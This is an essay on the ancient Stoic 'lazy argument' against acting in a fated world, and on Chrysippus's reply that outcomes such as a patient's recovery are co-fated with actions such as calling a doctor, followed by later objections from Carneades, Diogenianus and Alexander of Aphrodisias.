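# The lazy argument and Chrysippus's reply that some events are fated together

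## The lazy argument and the texts that preserve it

The lazy argument is an ancient argument that action is pointless if fate has already settled the outcome. The usual example is a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor. If the patient is fated to recover, they will recover with or without the doctor. If the patient is fated not to recover, the doctor will make no difference. One or the other is fated, so there is no reason to call. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, or idle argument, and its Latin name is *ignava ratio*.

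Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, but it is not obvious which step is wrong. The question was most pressing for the Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium (334–262 BC) founded in Athens, because they held that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus (c. 280–206 BC), the third head of the school, wrote the best-known reply.

### Wording and form

Two surviving texts give the argument in full. The earlier is *De Fato*, a dialogue that the Roman statesman Cicero wrote in 44 BC and H. Rackham translated into English in 1942. The other is *Contra Celsum*, a Greek work of the third century AD in which the Christian theologian Origen answers the pagan critic Celsus. The two versions are so alike that Soto (2024), in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, thinks it safe to assume a common source. Cicero merely shortens the third premise to "one or the other is fated", while Origen spells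 out both alternatives.

Let R stand for "you recover" and D for "you call a doctor". The argument then runs:

- P1. If R is fated, then R will happen whether or not D.
- P2. If not-R is fated, then not-R will happen whether or not D.
- P3. Either R is fated or not-R is fated.
- C. Therefore D is pointless.

This is a dilemma in which P3 offers two alternatives and the other premises lead from each to the same conclusion. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus (apud Eus., Praep. Ev. VI 8) a Source*, points out that they do so for different reasons. P1 makes the doctor unnecessary, since you will recover even if you do not call, while P2 makes the doctor insufficient, since you will stay ill even if you do. On Ferreira's analysis, calling has a point only if you will recover if you call and will not recover if you do not. A fated recovery rules out the second condition and a fated failure to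 recover rules out the first, so the two are never true together.

"Whether or not" can be read in a weak or a strong sense. Suppose you will in fact recover. In the weak sense, you will recover whether or not you call the doctor, simply because you will recover. P1 is then trivially true, but it is equally true of a patient whose life the doctor saves, so it cannot show that the doctor is useless. The conclusion follows only if P1 means that you *would* recover even if you did not call. That is a claim about a course of events that may never happen, and it needs its own defence. The argument sounds compelling partly because a listener can accept the weak reading of P1 and then draw a conclusion that requires the strong one.

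P3 also goes beyond the logical truth that you will either recover or not recover, because it adds that whichever happens is *fated*. Someone who thought that fate governs some events and leaves others to chance could reject P3, but the Stoics could not, because they held that everything is fated.

The conclusion is that calling the doctor would be in vain, not that the patient is unable to call. Soto reports that Susanne Bobzien, whose *Determinism and Freedom in Stoic Philosophy* (1998) is the standard modern treatment, takes this wording to imply that the patient can consciously choose whether to call. In the argument, then, the outcome is fixed but the action is open, which is an odd combination to use against people who believe that everything is fated. Vladimír Marko similarly argues in *Looking for the Lazy Argument Candidates* (2011) that the surviving version is not logically conclusive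 and suits a "part-time" fatalist, who exempts some things from fate.

Soto replaces recovery from illness with a promotion at work, and calling the doctor with working well or badly. The argument takes the same form for any outcome that someone might pursue and any means of pursuing it, which is why Cicero says that the same reasoning would do away with all action in life.

### Stoic fate, determinism and fatalism

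The argument's force against the Stoics depends on what they meant by fate. In popular stories, a fated ending comes about by one route or another. Cicero mocks several such stories in *De Fato*. In one, Daphitas was fated to die by falling from a horse. He kept away from horses and died by falling off a rock called "the horse".

The Stoics held that fate is an everlasting "ordering and sequence of causes" that brings about every event. *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom* (O'Keefe 2016) quotes a passage of Cicero's *On Divination* that calls this the fate of physics, as distinct from the fate of superstition. The Stoics derived the Greek word for fate, *heimarmenē*, from a phrase meaning a chain of causes. They also thought the chain carries out the plan of god, a mind that pervades the world and gets what he wills by arranging the causes that lead to it. If he means a patient to recover, he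 builds the recovery into the order of the world from the beginning.

Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, traces Stoic determinism to the claims that everything has a cause and that any given set of causes and surrounding conditions can have only one effect. Together these mean that the present state of the world fixes the next one, and so on without end.

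Determinism is the view that earlier causes settle every event, human choices included. Fatalism is the view that what will happen will happen whatever we do. Susan Sauvé Meyer's *Fate, Fatalism, and Agency in Stoicism* (1999) describes the inference from determinism to fatalism as a common fallacy among students meeting determinism for the first time. They reason that if everything is determined in advance, it does not matter what they decide. But a determinist can hold that decisions are among the causes. If a patient recovers because a doctor treated her, and the doctor came because she called, then earlier causes may have settled all three events without making the call any less effective. A fatalist about the recovery has to make the stronger claim that she would have recovered without the call.

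P1 and P2 are fatalist premises in this sense, so the argument works against the Stoics only if their determinism commits them to fatalism.

Some writers also use "fatalism" for the simpler thesis that whatever happens had to happen. Soto, following Marcelo Boeri, distinguishes this from the thesis that the future will come about no matter what happens in the meantime, and he counts the Stoics as fatalists only in the simpler sense. Below, "fatalism" always means the "whatever we do" thesis.

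### The version from eternal truth

Cicero adds that one can drop the word "fate" and keep the argument. If it has been true from all eternity that you will recover from this illness, then you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If it has been false, then you will not recover, whether or not you call one. He leaves the rest of the argument to the reader.

The missing third premise is that the statement "you will recover" has always been either true or false. This follows from bivalence, the principle that every statement, including one about the future, is either true or false, if we also assume that a statement about the future doesn't become true only when the event happens. The premise doesn't mention causes or gods. Someone who rejects Stoic physics can dismiss the version of the argument that relies on fate by denying that anything is fated. The version that relies on eternal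 truth is harder to dismiss, because most people will grant that a prediction is either right or wrong, even if nobody can yet tell which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* sets out the usual reasoning from eternal truth to the conclusion that action is pointless. Nobody can change the past. If "you will recover" was true a thousand years ago, its having been true is part of the past, so nobody can change that either. The recovery is then necessary, in the sense that nobody can affect it, and there is no point in deliberating about such things. The disputed step is from "it was true" to "nobody can affect it". The Academic sceptic Carneades later rejected that step while keeping bivalence.

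The Stoics saw little difference between the two versions, because Chrysippus used bivalence to prove that everything is fated. According to Cicero, he argued that if some motion had no cause, a statement predicting it would be neither true nor false. Since every statement is true or false, he concluded that every motion has a cause, so everything happens through earlier causes and therefore by fate.

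Cicero includes the second version because it threatens his own position as much as the Stoics'. At this point in *De Fato* he is defending the view that statements about the future are true or false even though no eternal chain of causes makes them so. He brings up the argument to say that it will not stop him from holding this view.

### Aristotle and Epicurus

Aristotle (384–322 BC) raised the worry about eternal truth before the Stoics, in chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, using the example of a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. He argues that if either the prediction that it will happen or the prediction that it won't is already true, the predicted outcome is necessary, and "there would be no need to deliberate or to take trouble". It makes no difference whether anyone made the prediction ten thousand years ago, as long as it would have been true.

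Aristotle also describes the belief that people would have to give up if this reasoning were right. They deliberate because they think that a certain result will follow if they do a certain thing, and will not follow if they don't. The patient needs the same two conditionals to have a reason to call the doctor. Aristotle raises the worry behind the lazy argument, but he does not state the dilemma or any premise containing "whether or not", so someone else gave the argument its form.

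He thought the conclusion plainly false, since people do bring things about by deliberating. It is less certain how he blocked it, because the chapter is very compressed. On the most common reading, he limits bivalence. "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is neither true nor false today, because the matter is still open, although "either there will be a sea battle or there will not" is true. Applied to the patient, this removes the third premise of the version based on eternal truth, because "You will recover" has been neither true nor false from all eternity.

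Epicurus (341–270 BC) also denied that every statement about the future is true or false. His example was Philoctetes, the Greek archer whom a snake bit on the way to Troy. Before the bite, Epicurus held, "Philoctetes will be wounded" was neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would not even accept that "either he will be wounded or he will not" was true, because he thought that one half would then have to be true, and that whatever is true in advance is necessary.

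This answers the version from eternal truth, but does not by itself address causes. Epicurus believed that the world consists of atoms moving through empty space. If earlier motions fixed all later ones, the patient's future would be settled whether or not statements about it were already true. So he also held that atoms occasionally make a small sideways motion, the swerve, which nothing determines in advance.

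Cicero dismissed the Epicurean denial of bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. He asked how a statement that is not true could fail to be false. Some Epicureans said that the whole "either ... or" statement is true although neither half is, which he found even more impudent. Yet he also wrote that, if forced to choose, he would rather give up bivalence than accept that everything happens by fate. Epicurus and Chrysippus agreed that bivalence and universal causation must be accepted or rejected together. Epicurus rejected both to save human action, while Chrysippus accepted both and so had to find the lazy argument's mistake elsewhere.

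### The Reaper

No one knows who first put the worry into the form of a dilemma. Soto notes Bobzien's suggestion that the lazy argument probably began as an extended version of another puzzle, the Reaper. *Some Sketchy Notes on the Reaper Argument* (Marko 2012) quotes the fullest account of the Reaper, by the late ancient commentator Ammonius. The argument runs that if you will reap, it is not the case that perhaps you will reap and perhaps you will not; you will reap, whatever happens. If you will not reap, you likewise will not, whatever happens. Since necessarily you will either reap or not reap, there is no room left for "perhaps".

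The Reaper closely resembles the lazy argument. Both have a pair of conditionals, one for each outcome, and a third premise that one outcome or the other must occur. The Reaper becomes the lazy argument if one replaces the vague "whatever happens" with "whether or not you call a doctor" and changes the conclusion from one about the word "perhaps" to one about the point of acting. Cicero's version from eternal truth is closest to the Reaper, since neither relies on fate.

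The Stoics did not invent the Reaper. According to an ancient anecdote, Zeno bought seven forms of it from a logician of the Dialectical school and paid double the price. Marko (2011) similarly holds that the layout of the lazy argument probably goes back to the Megarians, a school of logicians with close ties to the Dialecticians, and that someone later reworked it.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. An essay *On Fate* that survives under Plutarch's name mentions the Reaper and the lazy argument together, so ancient readers saw them as related, but it does not say that one came from the other. The earliest text that gives the wording of the Reaper dates from almost eight centuries after Zeno's purchase, and the puzzle may have changed a good deal by then. Bobzien's suggestion does explain why a version of the lazy argument without fate exists. If the argument began among logicians,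 someone may have added fate later, when turning it against the Stoics.

### What the argument was for

People mostly used the lazy argument to object to belief in fate rather than to recommend idleness. They wanted to show believers in fate that their view would abolish action, and expected them to abandon the view. Hildebrandt describes the traditional versions as arguing that belief in Stoic determinism leads to inaction, that this consequence is unacceptable, and that one should therefore reject the belief. O'Keefe considers the charge more serious than the modern complaint that determinism undermines moral responsibility, because it threatens the point of doing anything at all.

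Some people may have reasoned this way in earnest. Eusebius, a Christian bishop of the fourth century, wrote that ordinary people could be heard saying that a thing would happen if it was fated for them, and asking why they should trouble themselves. He asked who would not take the easier course once they believed this. Origen described the argument as one that someone might use to keep a sick man from seeing a doctor. But Eusebius was attacking the belief in fate, and Origen called the argument a sophism and paired it with a parody about begetting children.

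This kind of objection relies on something both sides accept. The Stoics agreed that calling a doctor can be worthwhile. They could not answer the objection by denying that the outcome is fated or that predictions are true or false. That left the first two premises, which Chrysippus attacked by arguing that the recovery may be fated only together with the call to the doctor.

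## Chrysippus's reply: some events are fated together

Chrysippus's books are lost, so the main evidence for his reply is a short passage in Cicero's *De Fato*, straight after the lazy argument. Cicero reports the distinction between simple and conjoined events, then gives several examples, ending with the patient and the doctor.

### The reply in Cicero

A simple event is one that is fated to happen whatever the person does or fails to do. Cicero's example is "Socrates will die on that day", where fate has fixed the day of his death. Scholars disagree about whether this example can be right.

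A conjoined event is fated only together with something else. Suppose it is fated that Laius, the legendary king of Thebes, will have a son, Oedipus. Nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because it is fated both that he will do so and that Oedipus will be born as a result. Chrysippus called such events "co-fated" (*confatalia* in Cicero's Latin).

The next example is Milo, a famous Greek wrestler. Someone predicts that Milo will wrestle at Olympia, and a listener concludes that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. The listener is wrong, because wrestling requires an opponent, so the prediction can come true only if Milo has one, even though it does not mention this.

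Chrysippus finds the same mistake in "you will recover whether or not you call a doctor". He says that calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering.

Chrysippus is attacking P1, the premise that if your recovery is fated, you will recover whether or not you call. Take a patient who will call a doctor and recover because of the treatment. All of this is fated, but she would not recover if she did not call, because then she would get no treatment. So P1, read in the strong sense that the lazy argument needs, is false of her. To accept it, we would have to hold her recovery fixed while removing the call, an earlier event in the same fated sequence, and nothing in the Stoic idea of fate justifies doing that.

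The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the point using conditionals. Even if earlier causes have settled that I will recover, "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can still be true. This conditional is about what would happen if I didn't seek treatment, so the fact that I will seek treatment does not make it false.

P2, the premise about patients who are fated not to recover, fails in a similar way. A patient may die because she did not call a doctor who would have saved her, and her death is then co-fated with her failure to call. P2 may be true of someone with an incurable disease, but then the doctor is useless because of the disease, as even someone who did not believe in fate would say. Soto therefore reads Chrysippus as rejecting P1 and P2 in cases where people deliberate. Chrysippus does not dispute P3.

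Chrysippus's reply only removes a supposed reason for not calling a doctor. A patient who calls one may still not recover, and she cannot learn from the reply which outcome is fated.

### What connects co-fated events

For the call to the doctor and the patient's recovery to be fated together, the two events must be connected. It isn't enough that both are fated, because the Stoics hold that everything is fated, including next week's weather in Sparta, which has nothing to do with her health.

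Ricardo Salles, in a definition that Soto quotes, says that a future event is co-fated with a present one if and only if it is fated both to happen and to happen because of the present one. Soto gives the example of a student whose graduation is co-fated with her studying, meaning it is fated that she will graduate as a result of studying.

The definition fits the patient and Laius well, but Milo less well. It would be odd to say that Milo wrestles because he has an opponent, and having an opponent is part of the match rather than something that happens before it. Later in *De Fato*, Cicero reports a distinction between what an event requires and what brings it about. Only the latter counts as a cause, so by that standard the opponent is not a cause of the wrestling.

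Soto finds both causal and conceptual links in Chrysippus's examples. The link in Milo's case is conceptual, because it depends on what "wrestle" means. The example still shows that one cannot always add "whether or not that happens" to "this will happen". The Laius example shows that a causal link can also rule out adding those words.

### The cloak, the enemy and the boxer

More examples survive in the *Praeparatio Evangelica* of Eusebius, which E. H. Gifford translated in 1903. Eusebius copied long extracts from Diogenianus, whom Ferreira identifies as an Epicurean. Diogenianus summarises the second book of Chrysippus's *On Fate* to attack it, but Ferreira points out that he repeatedly inserts "he says", which helps to separate Chrysippus's views from Diogenianus's own.

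According to Diogenianus, Chrysippus said that a cloak's survival is not fated "simply", but along with its owner taking care of it. Likewise, a man's escape from his enemies is fated along with him running away from them, and the birth of children along with a man wanting to sleep with a woman. The contrast between what is fated simply and what is fated along with something else matches the distinction in Cicero.

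The fullest example is the boxer Hegesarchus. Someone predicts that he will leave the ring without taking a single blow. Chrysippus said it would be absurd to tell Hegesarchus to fight with his hands down because he is fated to be untouched. The prediction was based on his skill at guarding himself, so advice to drop his guard relies on the prediction while removing the reason for believing it. A reviewer of Salles's *The Stoics on Determinism and Compatibilism* (2005), writing in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* in 2007, credited Salles as the only scholar to have explained the example through the rules of Greek boxing.

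A prediction of recovery may rest on similar grounds. If a friend predicts your recovery because he knows you always call the doctor promptly, his prediction is not a reason to skip the call this time.

Diogenianus also reports Chrysippus as saying that many things cannot happen unless we want them and put great effort into them. This extends the reply from outward actions to the states of mind behind them. Otherwise someone could apply the lazy argument to decisions, and say that if it is fated that I will call the doctor, I will call whether or not I decide to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this with the example of someone who is offered a job, thinks it over and accepts. Even if the acceptance was fated, it resulted from the thinking, and it does not follow that the person would have accepted without it.

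### Origen's parody

Origen answers the lazy argument with a parallel one. If it is fated that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman. If it is fated that you will not have children, you will not have them either way. One or the other is fated, so sleeping with a woman is pointless.

Soto, citing Bobzien (1998), says the Stoics often argued this way, constructing an argument with the same logical form as their opponent's but an obviously false or absurd conclusion. A valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, so something must be wrong with the argument about children. Any flaw in its form is also a flaw in the argument about the doctor.

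The parody also helps to locate the fault. If "whether or not" has its strong sense, the conclusion follows from the premises, so at least one premise must be false. A Stoic accepts that one outcome or the other is fated, and the premise about childlessness may be true of an infertile man. But it is false that a man who is fated to have children would have them even without sleeping with a woman. The only support for that premise was the assumption that whatever is fated will happen whether or not anything else does, and P1 rests on the same assumption. Anyone who still claims that a particular patient would recover without a doctor needs some other reason, such as the mildness of the illness.

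All three sources use the example of begetting children. Cicero gives the case of Laius, Origen uses the example in the parody of the lazy argument, and Diogenianus lists the birth of children among Chrysippus's examples. The example therefore probably goes back to Chrysippus, even though Origen does not name him here.

Origen also tells the story of Laius, to defend the view that Jesus could foretell Judas's betrayal without causing it. The oracle warned Laius not to have children, because any son he had would kill him. Origen reasons that an oracle would not have commanded the impossible, so Laius was able to obey. The warning was conditional, and the disaster came about through what Laius chose to do.

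### Patients who recover without a doctor

The doctor example differs from Cicero's others. Nobody can wrestle without an opponent, and in the ancient world nobody could father a child without intercourse, but people often recover from illnesses without seeing a doctor. If events were co-fated only when one could never happen without the other, recovery would not be co-fated with calling a doctor, and the reply would fail in the case it was meant to deal with.

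Hildebrandt concludes that Chrysippus must have meant something broader. On her reading, which follows Bobzien's, an event is co-fated with every causal factor that was necessary for it, including factors that were necessary only in the circumstances. A doctor is not necessary for recovery in general, but may be necessary for a patient with a particular disease and constitution. Hildebrandt notes that Tad Brennan (2005) interprets the reply differently. Brennan also objects that the reply does not show that deliberation has a point.

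Diogenianus's examples support the broader reading. A neglected cloak sometimes survives, and soldiers who stand their ground sometimes live. Leaving a boxing match unhurt does not by definition involve keeping up one's guard, since the opponent might be hopeless or fall over. In each case the precaution is necessary given the circumstances, but not in every possible situation. Origen adds a similar restriction when he returns from the example of children to that of the patient. He says that *if* the recovery is to come about through medicine, the physician must be called, so calling the physician is not in vain.

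On this reading, the reply does not imply that a patient should call a doctor for every illness. Someone with a slight cold may well recover whether or not she calls. P1 is then true of her, but because of the nature of colds rather than fate. To judge whether a call is worthwhile, a patient has to consider the disease and the treatment, just as she would if she had never heard of fate.

Requiring the factor to be necessary in the circumstances is also slightly stricter than Salles's definition. Suppose a patient calls a doctor and recovers because of the treatment, but her neighbour would have called if she had not. Her recovery happened because of her call, so it meets Salles's definition. Yet she would have recovered without calling, so P1 is true of her. The reply therefore refutes P1 only where the outcome would not have happened without the action.

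### The day of Socrates's death

Cicero's example of a simple event, "Socrates will die *on that day*", is harder to explain, because the day of a person's death seems to depend on many things, including what the person does. Socrates died when he did because an Athenian court condemned him and he drank hemlock instead of escaping. "Socrates will die" would have been a natural choice, since he is mortal and nothing he does can change that. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls Cicero's example "quite inapt".

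David Sedley, in *Chrysippus on psychophysical causality* (1993), defends the text as it stands. Sedley's interpretation, as Ferreira sets it out, starts from a story in Plato's *Crito* that Cicero also mentions elsewhere. In prison, Socrates dreamed that he would die on the third day. Sedley accepts that the actual route to his death was as fated as the death itself, but thinks that other routes also led to the same day. Socrates might have escaped and been caught again, or fallen ill on the run, and would still have died on that date. This reading fits well with Cicero's statement that the day was fixed whatever Socrates did.

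Bobzien objects that this interpretation leaves no way of telling which events are simple. If it is right, God has decided that some outcomes will come about by any route and others by only one, and the choice looks more or less random to human beings. Chrysippus's reply would then give a lazy patient a new excuse for not calling a doctor, since he could say that perhaps it is simply fated that he will die of this disease.

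This is a serious difficulty, because the reply was meant to show that calling a doctor can make a difference. Any theory has to allow that some diseases are incurable and that a patient may not know whether he has one. Medical knowledge can help with that uncertainty, but not with the possibility that god has arranged for a curable patient to die on a certain day, one way or another.

Bobzien offers two other explanations. One is that Cicero made up the example of a simple event, and Chrysippus gave none because he thought that everything is fated along with something else. The other is that the original example was "Socrates will die" or "you will die", which follows from being mortal, and that Cicero or his source altered it. Both explanations make Chrysippus's position more coherent but assume that Cicero misreported him.

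Diogenianus provides some support for the view that the original example was about mortality. He says that we do not call a man's death conditional on this or that, but say that he will die whatever anyone does to prevent it, and that every human being is capable of feeling pain, whether they wish it or not. Soto uses this passage to explain what Chrysippus meant by a simple event. In Eusebius's text, however, the remark belongs to Diogenianus's own criticism and not to the views he attributes to Chrysippus. It is therefore weaker evidence for what Chrysippus wrote, though it shows what an ancient reader would naturally have counted as simply fated.

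Ferreira tries to keep both Cicero's wording and the idea that everything is fated along with something else. He suggests that "simple" and "conjoined" apply to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Socrates will die on that day" is a general description, compatible with hemlock, illness or an accident, so it can serve as an unconditional prediction, like the one in the dream, even though the actual death had particular causes. "Milo will wrestle" is more specific because it implies an opponent. On this view, P1 and P2 are true only when the outcome is described in very general terms.

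Cicero's wording partly supports Ferreira's reading. He introduces the distinction as one among things, but then calls the words "he will wrestle" conjoined, as if the distinction applied to statements. The doctor example is a problem for this reading, because "You will recover" does not imply that anyone calls a doctor, any more than "Socrates will die on that day" implies hemlock. To count as conjoined, the outcome would have to be described more fully, for instance as recovery through treatment. Also, describing an event without its cause does not show that it would have happened whatever the cause. Bobzien's suggestion that the Socrates example was originally about mortality avoids these problems, but it requires changing the text.

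### Did Diogenianus report a reply to the lazy argument?

Bobzien and Soto treat Cicero and Diogenianus as two sources for the same reply. Ferreira argues instead that Diogenianus preserves Chrysippus's answer to a related objection, that nobody can deserve praise or blame if everything is fated.

Diogenianus summarizes the objection without quoting it, saying only that fate seemed to destroy our readiness to act in connection with blame, praise and exhortation, along with everything that seems to happen through us. Bobzien concentrates on the readiness to act, which she takes to be the opposite of idleness. Ferreira thinks the rest of the phrase matters too. Neither Cicero's nor Origen's version of the lazy argument mentions praise and blame or uses the notion of what depends on us.

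He finds the same concern in what Diogenianus attributes to Chrysippus. Chrysippus says that many things come from us and are still fated as part of the organisation of the whole. Chrysippus also quotes lines from Homer's *Odyssey* in which Odysseus's companions die through their own recklessness, and Zeus complains that mortals blame the gods for troubles they bring on themselves. These passages are about who is responsible for a disaster, not whether it is worth making an effort.

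The difference between the two athletes also supports Ferreira. A boxer can earn praise by keeping up his guard and so winning, but nobody praises a wrestler for having an opponent. R. W. Sharples had already inferred from this difference that Chrysippus made his point in more than one place, with different examples, but Bobzien thought this unlikely.

Ferreira reconstructs the objection as follows:

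- People deserve praise or blame for an outcome only if it depends on them.
- An outcome depends on them if and only if it comes from them.
- An outcome comes from them if and only if it happens if they act and does not happen if they do not.
- If determinism is true, those two conditionals are never both true.
- Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody deserves praise or blame.

On Ferreira's analysis, the lazy argument tries to prove the fourth line, so Chrysippus could use the same reply against both objections. If the cloak will survive if and only if its owner looks after it, then looking after it has a point, and its survival also comes from the owner.

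Ferreira calls his reconstruction conjectural and admits that Diogenianus may have phrased the objection in his own Epicurean vocabulary. Diogenianus, Cicero and Origen all use the example of begetting children, which suggests that the two discussions drew on common material even if they answered different objections. If Ferreira is right, the examples of the cloak and the boxer are only indirect evidence for how Chrysippus answered the lazy argument. They would still show that he counted events as co-fated when one was needed for the other only in the circumstances, which is how Bobzien and Hildebrandt understand the example of the doctor.

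## Objections and other answers, from Carneades to Leibniz

Chrysippus's reply shows that a fated recovery may depend on calling a doctor, but not that a patient whose call is also fated has any real say in making it. Most later critics pressed this point by arguing about what is "up to us", the ancient phrase for what lies in our power and can earn us praise or blame.

### Carneades's stronger argument

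Carneades (214–129 BC) headed the Academy, the school that Plato had founded. According to Cicero, he thought the lazy argument was carelessly put together and used a different one:

1. If everything happens through earlier causes, all events form a tightly connected natural web.
2. If so, necessity brings everything about.
3. If necessity brings everything about, nothing is in our power.
4. But something is in our power.
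5. If everything happens by fate, everything happens through earlier causes.
6. Therefore not everything happens by fate.

Carneades' argument omits the words "whether or not", so Chrysippus's reply does not apply to it. Carneades can agree that the patient would not recover without calling a doctor. He objects that causes from long before her birth made the call unavoidable.

Chrysippus would have rejected the second line, since Cicero says that he accepted earlier causes for everything but denied necessity. The deeper disagreement is about what makes an action in our power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carneades thought that an action is in our power only if we can make things turn out otherwise. The Stoics thought it enough that fate brings the action about through us, whether or not we could do the opposite. Anyone who shares Carneades's view of power will find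 his argument hard to resist, but the argument gives a Stoic no reason to adopt that view.

Carneades denied that an event is fated just because it was always true that it would happen. Suppose it was always true that Scipio would capture the Spanish town of Numantia. Cicero, following Carneades, says this was true simply because Scipio was going to capture it, and no eternal chain of causes had to guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a statement about the past. "Tim O'Keefe was adopted in 1968" is true because his parents adopted him that year, not because of a present effect such as his memory of being told so. Likewise, a statement about the future does not need present causes to make it true.

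The version of the lazy argument that relies on eternal truth can be answered by distinguishing what has always been true from what causes an event. If a patient will recover because of treatment, it has always been true that she will recover, but only the treatment cures her. If she were going to stay at home and die instead, a different statement would always have been true.

Carneades held that not even Apollo could foretell an event unless its causes already existed, because a god could learn of the event only from its causes. On this view, it was always true that Oedipus would kill his father, but Apollo could not have known it.

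Carneades advised the Epicureans to drop the swerve and say instead that the mind has voluntary motions with no external, earlier cause. Such motions are not wholly uncaused. When people call a jar empty, they mean that it has no water, wine or oil, not that it contains a vacuum. Similarly, someone who wants a thing "without a cause" wants it without an outside cause. A voluntary motion is caused by its own nature, which is to be in our power, just as an atom falls because of its own weight. But while weight explains why all atoms fall, the nature of voluntary motion cannot explain why one patient calls a doctor and another stays in bed, since it is the same in both.

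### Diogenianus and the rolling cylinder

The Epicurean Diogenianus, who preserved Chrysippus's examples of the cloak and the boxer, used them to argue against him. In the passage Ferreira translates, he says that what depends on us and what is fated are as opposed as sweet and bitter. Fated things happen whether we want them or not, while things that depend on us happen through our effort or fail to happen through our carelessness. He concludes that if a cloak survives because its owner looks after it, its survival is not fated.

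Chrysippus held that fate includes what depends on us. He had no reason to accept Diogenianus's definition of fate, which fits only simple events. Ferreira suggests that Diogenianus relied on the Epicurean doctrine that people share basic notions of things like fate, and that he thought Chrysippus had altered those notions.

Diogenianus has a better objection, which does not depend on this definition. He says the owner controls whether the cloak survives only if both looking after it and neglecting it are in his power. This is close to Carneades's demand for a real alternative.

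Chrysippus answered this demand with an account of how actions come about. The Stoics held that an action starts with an impression, such as the thought that a doctor might help, and that the person acts only if the mind assents to that impression. Cicero reports the objection that if the causes of our desires lie outside us, then our desires, assents and actions are not in our power, and praise and punishment are unjust.

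In reply, Chrysippus compared the mind to a cylinder. A cylinder needs a push to start moving, but it rolls because of its shape, and a spinning top given the same push will spin. In the same way, an impression comes from outside, but whether a person assents to it depends on what that person is like. Cicero says that Chrysippus therefore counted the impression as a "proximate" cause of assent, not the "principal" one.

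If two patients have the same pain and get the same advice, but only one calls a doctor, the difference must lie in the patients. Chrysippus thought the call was up to them in this sense. Hildebrandt quotes the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, who reports that Chrysippus would not listen to wicked or lazy people who took refuge in fate as if in a temple. The Latin word Gellius uses for "lazy", *ignavus*, is the one that gives the *ignava ratio* its name.

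The difficulty is that fate also shaped each patient's character, as Chrysippus seems to have accepted. In another part of Gellius's report, which Soto quotes, Chrysippus says that people with bad characters go wrong through their own impulses and that this too follows from fate. Soto objects that the Stoic account is circular, since it amounts to saying that we are responsible because it is our nature to be responsible.

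Hildebrandt defends Chrysippus with an everyday example. If I eat a piece of chocolate cake and say it was not up to me because my parents gave me a love of chocolate, most people will not accept the excuse. The same reasoning is less persuasive for someone whose upbringing made them cruel, and philosophers still disagree about whether people must be the ultimate source of their actions to be responsible for them. But the cylinder analogy is still a reply to a patient who says that fate, and not he, will decide whether he calls a doctor, because on Chrysippus's account fate settles the matter through the patient's own decision.

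### Alexander's three versions

Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian, wrote his own *On Fate* around AD 200. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexander of Aphrodisias*, he dedicated it to the emperors Septimius Severus and Caracalla in thanks for his appointment to an endowed chair. Hildebrandt finds three versions of the lazy argument in the work.

The first, in chapter XI, is about deliberation. If earlier causes settle what we do, as they settle the movement of a rolling cylinder, we must do the same thing whether or not we deliberate, and deliberation gains us nothing. Alexander thought this absurd, partly because he followed Aristotle in holding that nature does nothing in vain.

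Alexander's argument is the lazy argument with a decision replacing the recovery and deliberation replacing the doctor. The decision may be co-fated with the deliberation that led to it, as with the person who thinks over a job offer and accepts it. Removing the deliberation would change the causes, so determinism does not imply that the decision would have been the same. Alexander's premise may be true of someone who had already made up his mind, but then that person's stubbornness made the deliberation useless.

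In *The Stoic Life* (2005), Tad Brennan defends a related objection. According to Hildebrandt, he argues that deliberation makes sense only if a person can choose between at least two options. Hildebrandt replies that both options are open to the patient in the sense that nothing except her own nature prevents her from taking either. The patient also does not yet know which she will take, and she deliberates to find out which is better.

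In chapter XVI Alexander predicts that people who believe in Stoic determinism will give up whatever takes effort and choose easy pleasures. Eusebius makes a similar prediction and imagines how such a believer would answer someone urging him to improve. The believer would say that if he is fated to want to be better, he will want it without the advice, and if he is not, they are both wasting their time. This reasoning overlooks that he may be fated to improve *because* someone persuades him. But even if believers would be wrong to become lazy, they might still do so.

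The third version, in chapter XXI, relies on that risk. Alexander supposes that we cannot tell whether Stoic determinism is true, and asks whether it would be more dangerous to believe it when it is false or to reject it when it is true.

| | Stoic determinism is true | Stoic determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| **You believe it** | You are right. Alexander does not discuss this case. | You are wrong, and may neglect things that you could and should have done. |
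| **You reject it** | You are wrong, but only in words, because you do what you were always going to do. | You are right, and you deliberate and make an effort. |

Alexander concludes that it is safer to reject determinism. His argument resembles Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God by comparing what one stands to gain or lose. But Hildebrandt points out that Alexander compares only the risks of the two beliefs and ignores their possible benefits. Alexander also offers no evidence that determinism is false.

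The case against believing in fate depends on whether the belief makes people lazy. Alexander's only reason for thinking it does is that believers will expect the same outcome whatever they do. Hildebrandt doubts that many people would expect this after hearing Chrysippus's reply. She offers two better reasons why the belief might make people lazy. They might decide that their characters are not up to them and use this as an excuse. Or they might be persuaded by another argument of Brennan's, that they cannot know which of their actions are co-fated with the outcomes they want. For example, a drowning child may be saved by someone else, and if the outcome is already settled, nobody can change how likely it is. Hildebrandt says that these reasons only have to seem good to ordinary people for the risk to be real.

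Brennan is right about likelihood if it means the chance of an outcome given all its causes, since in a deterministic world that chance is always zero or one. But nobody at the pond knows all the causes. Given what a bystander knows, the child is more likely to live if the bystander jumps in, and he has to decide on that basis.

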